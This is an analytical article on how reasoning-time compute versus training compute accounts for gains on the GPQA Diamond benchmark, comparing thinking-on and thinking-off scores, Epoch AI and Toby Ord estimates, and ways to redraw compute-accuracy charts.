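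The researchers call several aspects of their method "quite suspicious". They had few models to fit, and some scores may reflect test questions in the training data. They also ignored that later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. This makes the fitted curve too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too small. The estimate could instead be too large if GPT-4o was already above the curve, because it would then include an advantage GPT-4o had before OpenAI built o1.

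A gain of 9 or 10 also applies only to the test it was measured on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain at its longest thinking setting was four times as large on one mathematics test as on GPQA. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

### The same models with thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without extended thinking. When both modes use the same trained model, training compute is identical, so the difference in score comes from inference. Vals AI tested several of these models in both modes on GPQA Diamond.

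| Model | Thinking off (%) | Tokens | Thinking on (%) | Tokens | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1 | 2,880 | 85.4 | 6,770 | 23.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65.2 | 1,830 | 84.3 | 6,770 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 | 1,760 | 75.3 | 13,570 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6 | 1,960 | 85.9 | 10,490 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3 | 2,490 | 80.3 | 9,400 | 4.0 |

The token counts are averages per question. Vals AI doesn't define them, and they may include the prompt, which is long when it contains worked examples. If so, thinking lengthened the models' output by a larger factor than the table suggests.

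Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model from xAI, goes from below all the usual expert lines to above all of them. At Denain's rate, its 23-point gain corresponds to an 86-fold increase in training compute. The two Claude models' gains correspond to only about a 3- to 5-fold increase, even though their token counts rose by larger factors. DeepSeek V3.2's 4-point gain could be due to chance.

The number of extra tokens seems to be a poor predictor of how much accuracy improves. Grok 4 Fast gained 23 points with 2.4 times as many tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 8 points with nearly 8 times as many. One likely reason is that the Claude models already do well with short answers, so they have less room to improve. The Grok modes may also differ in training, since Vals AI lists them as separate versions.

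Switching thinking off doesn't always make a model use fewer tokens. For the September 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Vals AI lists about 6,300 tokens in both modes, and the score is 5 points higher with thinking off. Labelling chart points by mode alone would therefore misrepresent this model.

### How much comes from training and how much from thinking

Reasoning models might do better because training improved them, or because they write more. Epoch AI compared Claude models to separate the two effects. It attributed the gain between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training, and the additional gain from extended thinking to inference. The two contributions were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale of compute, so if the total gain were a factor of 10, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

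This division is weak because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). Using Epoch AI's data, he drew a trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths of working and extended it back to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. At that length, the newer model would be 9 points ahead on GPQA. Ord attributes those 9 points to reinforcement learning and the remaining 15, or 63% of the gain, to longer working at inference.

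The two results are closer than they look, because most of the disagreement is about how to count the extra words in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's supposedly ordinary answers. Ord estimates that Claude's working became up to 30 times as long on a mathematics test. If the increase on GPQA was similar, the 15-point gain works out to about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and writing 2.5 times as many tokens would be worth about 4 points. Epoch AI's method counts those 4 points as training, which would make the split 13 points for training and 11 for thinking.

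Ord's approach suits a compute chart better because it compares the models at the same inference compute. But it relies on extending a straight line to answers shorter than any Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave. Like Epoch AI's approach, it also assumes that the older Claude is the right starting point. Ord points out that if Anthropic also improved the newer model in other ways, the 9 points overstate the effect of reinforcement learning.

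Reasoning training makes long working useful, so attributing 63% to inference doesn't mean that an ordinary model could gain those points just by using more computation. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each problem in a mathematics competition 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9% to 13%. R1 scored 80% with single answers. A reasoning model can correct earlier mistakes as it works, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another.

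One result for GPQA seems to contradict this. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports that GPT-4o averaged 48% on the Diamond set but reached 74% when it had five attempts and a perfect checker picked out any correct one. The best reasoning model averaged 78%, so the paper treats the remaining gap as small. But on a four-option test, five blind guesses include the right answer with probability

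1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

GPT-4o's 74% is no better than that. The result says little about whether GPT-4o had a hidden ability to solve these questions.

Longer output also can't account for all the progress since 2024. In Vals AI's tests, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50% with 1,740 tokens per question, and Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off scored 80% with 1,960 tokens. Since the lengths are nearly the same, the 30-point difference must come from the models, whether from larger pretraining, better data or reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies can separate those causes without compute figures for these models.

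### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each full generation of OpenAI's main models took roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 (August 2025) probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025). GPT-5 still did much better on GPQA, scoring 85.7% to GPT-4.5's 71.4% in OpenAI's own results.

Before reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer could have matched GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million, without spending more on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by task, but it explains why a company would choose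 a smaller base model.

Adding the new reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time. Reinforcement learning requires experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems take time to design. Competitors were also putting pressure on OpenAI to release something soon. A smaller model is cheaper to run, which matters more when it writes at length, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced OpenAI's decision.

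Figures for training compute leave out experiments, so GPT-5 isn't evidence that OpenAI needed less computation overall. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of the compute that would once have gone into a larger final run probably went into finding a better way to train a smaller one.

Epoch AI expected this pattern to be temporary. It cites one estimate that compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and would then make the whole training run larger. The prediction can't be tested on OpenAI's later models because they have no public compute estimates.

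### Repairing the compute axis

The simplest fix is to plot only ordinary models. This is easy for models released before September 2024, when no major reasoning model was available, but none of those with a compute estimate came close to the expert line. Later ordinary models reached the line, but reasoning training had influenced many of them.

DeepSeek-V3 would stay on the chart because it answers without extended thinking, but some of its improvement over earlier DeepSeek models on Diamond comes from training on R1's worked solutions. In DeepSeek's tests, Diamond scores rose from 35% for DeepSeek-V2 to 41% for V2.5 and 59% for V3, while training compute rose only from 1.0 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 46 points per tenfold increase in compute, nearly four times Denain's rate. When DeepSeek trained V2.5 on solutions from R1 as an experiment, its answers to one set of mathematics problems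 became twice as long, and its score rose from 75% to 83%.

Epoch AI's 42% for DeepSeek-V2 is close to DeepSeek's own score for V2.5 and 7 points above its score for V2, so the online service had probably switched to V2.5 by the time of the test. Even at the lower score, V2 about matches the non-experts, so the lowest training compute at their level of accuracy is still near 10²⁴ FLOP.

Another fix is to add the compute used for reinforcement learning to the horizontal axis. This counts the compute correctly, but it explains almost none of R1's gain, because it moves the point by only 0.02 orders of magnitude. Adding the two also gives equal weight to operations that aren't interchangeable. Epoch AI thinks that when post-training used a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, tripling it was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. On that estimate, one operation of post-training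 was worth about 100 of pretraining.

That advantage shrinks as reinforcement-learning compute grows. Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers typically have to multiply reinforcement-learning compute by 10,000 to match the gain from multiplying inference compute by 100. Developers could make such large increases only because they started with so little reinforcement-learning compute. A fixed conversion factor would therefore be wrong for later models.

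The data on reasoning training are also poor. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that reasoning stages typically take 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but that developers disagree on what these stages include. Some count training on written solutions as well as reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP and relied heavily on material written by other AI systems.

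Giving inference compute its own axis addresses the problem more directly. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) did this for 19 open models on five tests, including GPQA Diamond, in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They estimated the operations each model used per question from the model's design and the length of its answers. The estimates include the work of relating each token to all earlier ones, which grows with the square of the length and which the usual two-operations-per-parameter rule leaves out.

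Accuracy rose quickly with inference compute at first, then levelled off, at a higher level of compute on GPQA than on easier tests. Small models that reasoned at length often matched the accuracy of models several times their size, sometimes with less compute per question. Developers can therefore make up for a smaller model with longer thinking, up to a point.

With two kinds of compute, an expert line no longer has a single crossing point. It has a different one for each amount of inference compute, I, and so does the non-expert line. The width of the human range becomes

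W(I) = log₁₀(C_expert(I) / C_non-expert(I))

A chart that compares GPT-4's short answers with R1's long ones mixes two values of I, so the width it shows is not the width for either answer length.

Average inference compute is hard to hold fixed, however, because models write more on questions that are hard for them. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. A weak model may therefore appear far along the inference axis because the questions are hard for it, and comparing models at their natural output lengths can make thinking look less useful than it is. Running each model at several set limits avoids much of this problem, but few testers do this on GPQA.

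For now, the most practical chart would show each model's scores with short and long reasoning as two points, one above the other, and fit a separate curve to each set. Scores could still differ widely between models that reason at similar length. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B both used about 1,850 tokens per question in Vals AI's tests, but Maverick scored 19 points higher with less than a third of the training compute, largely because a bigger model had helped train it.
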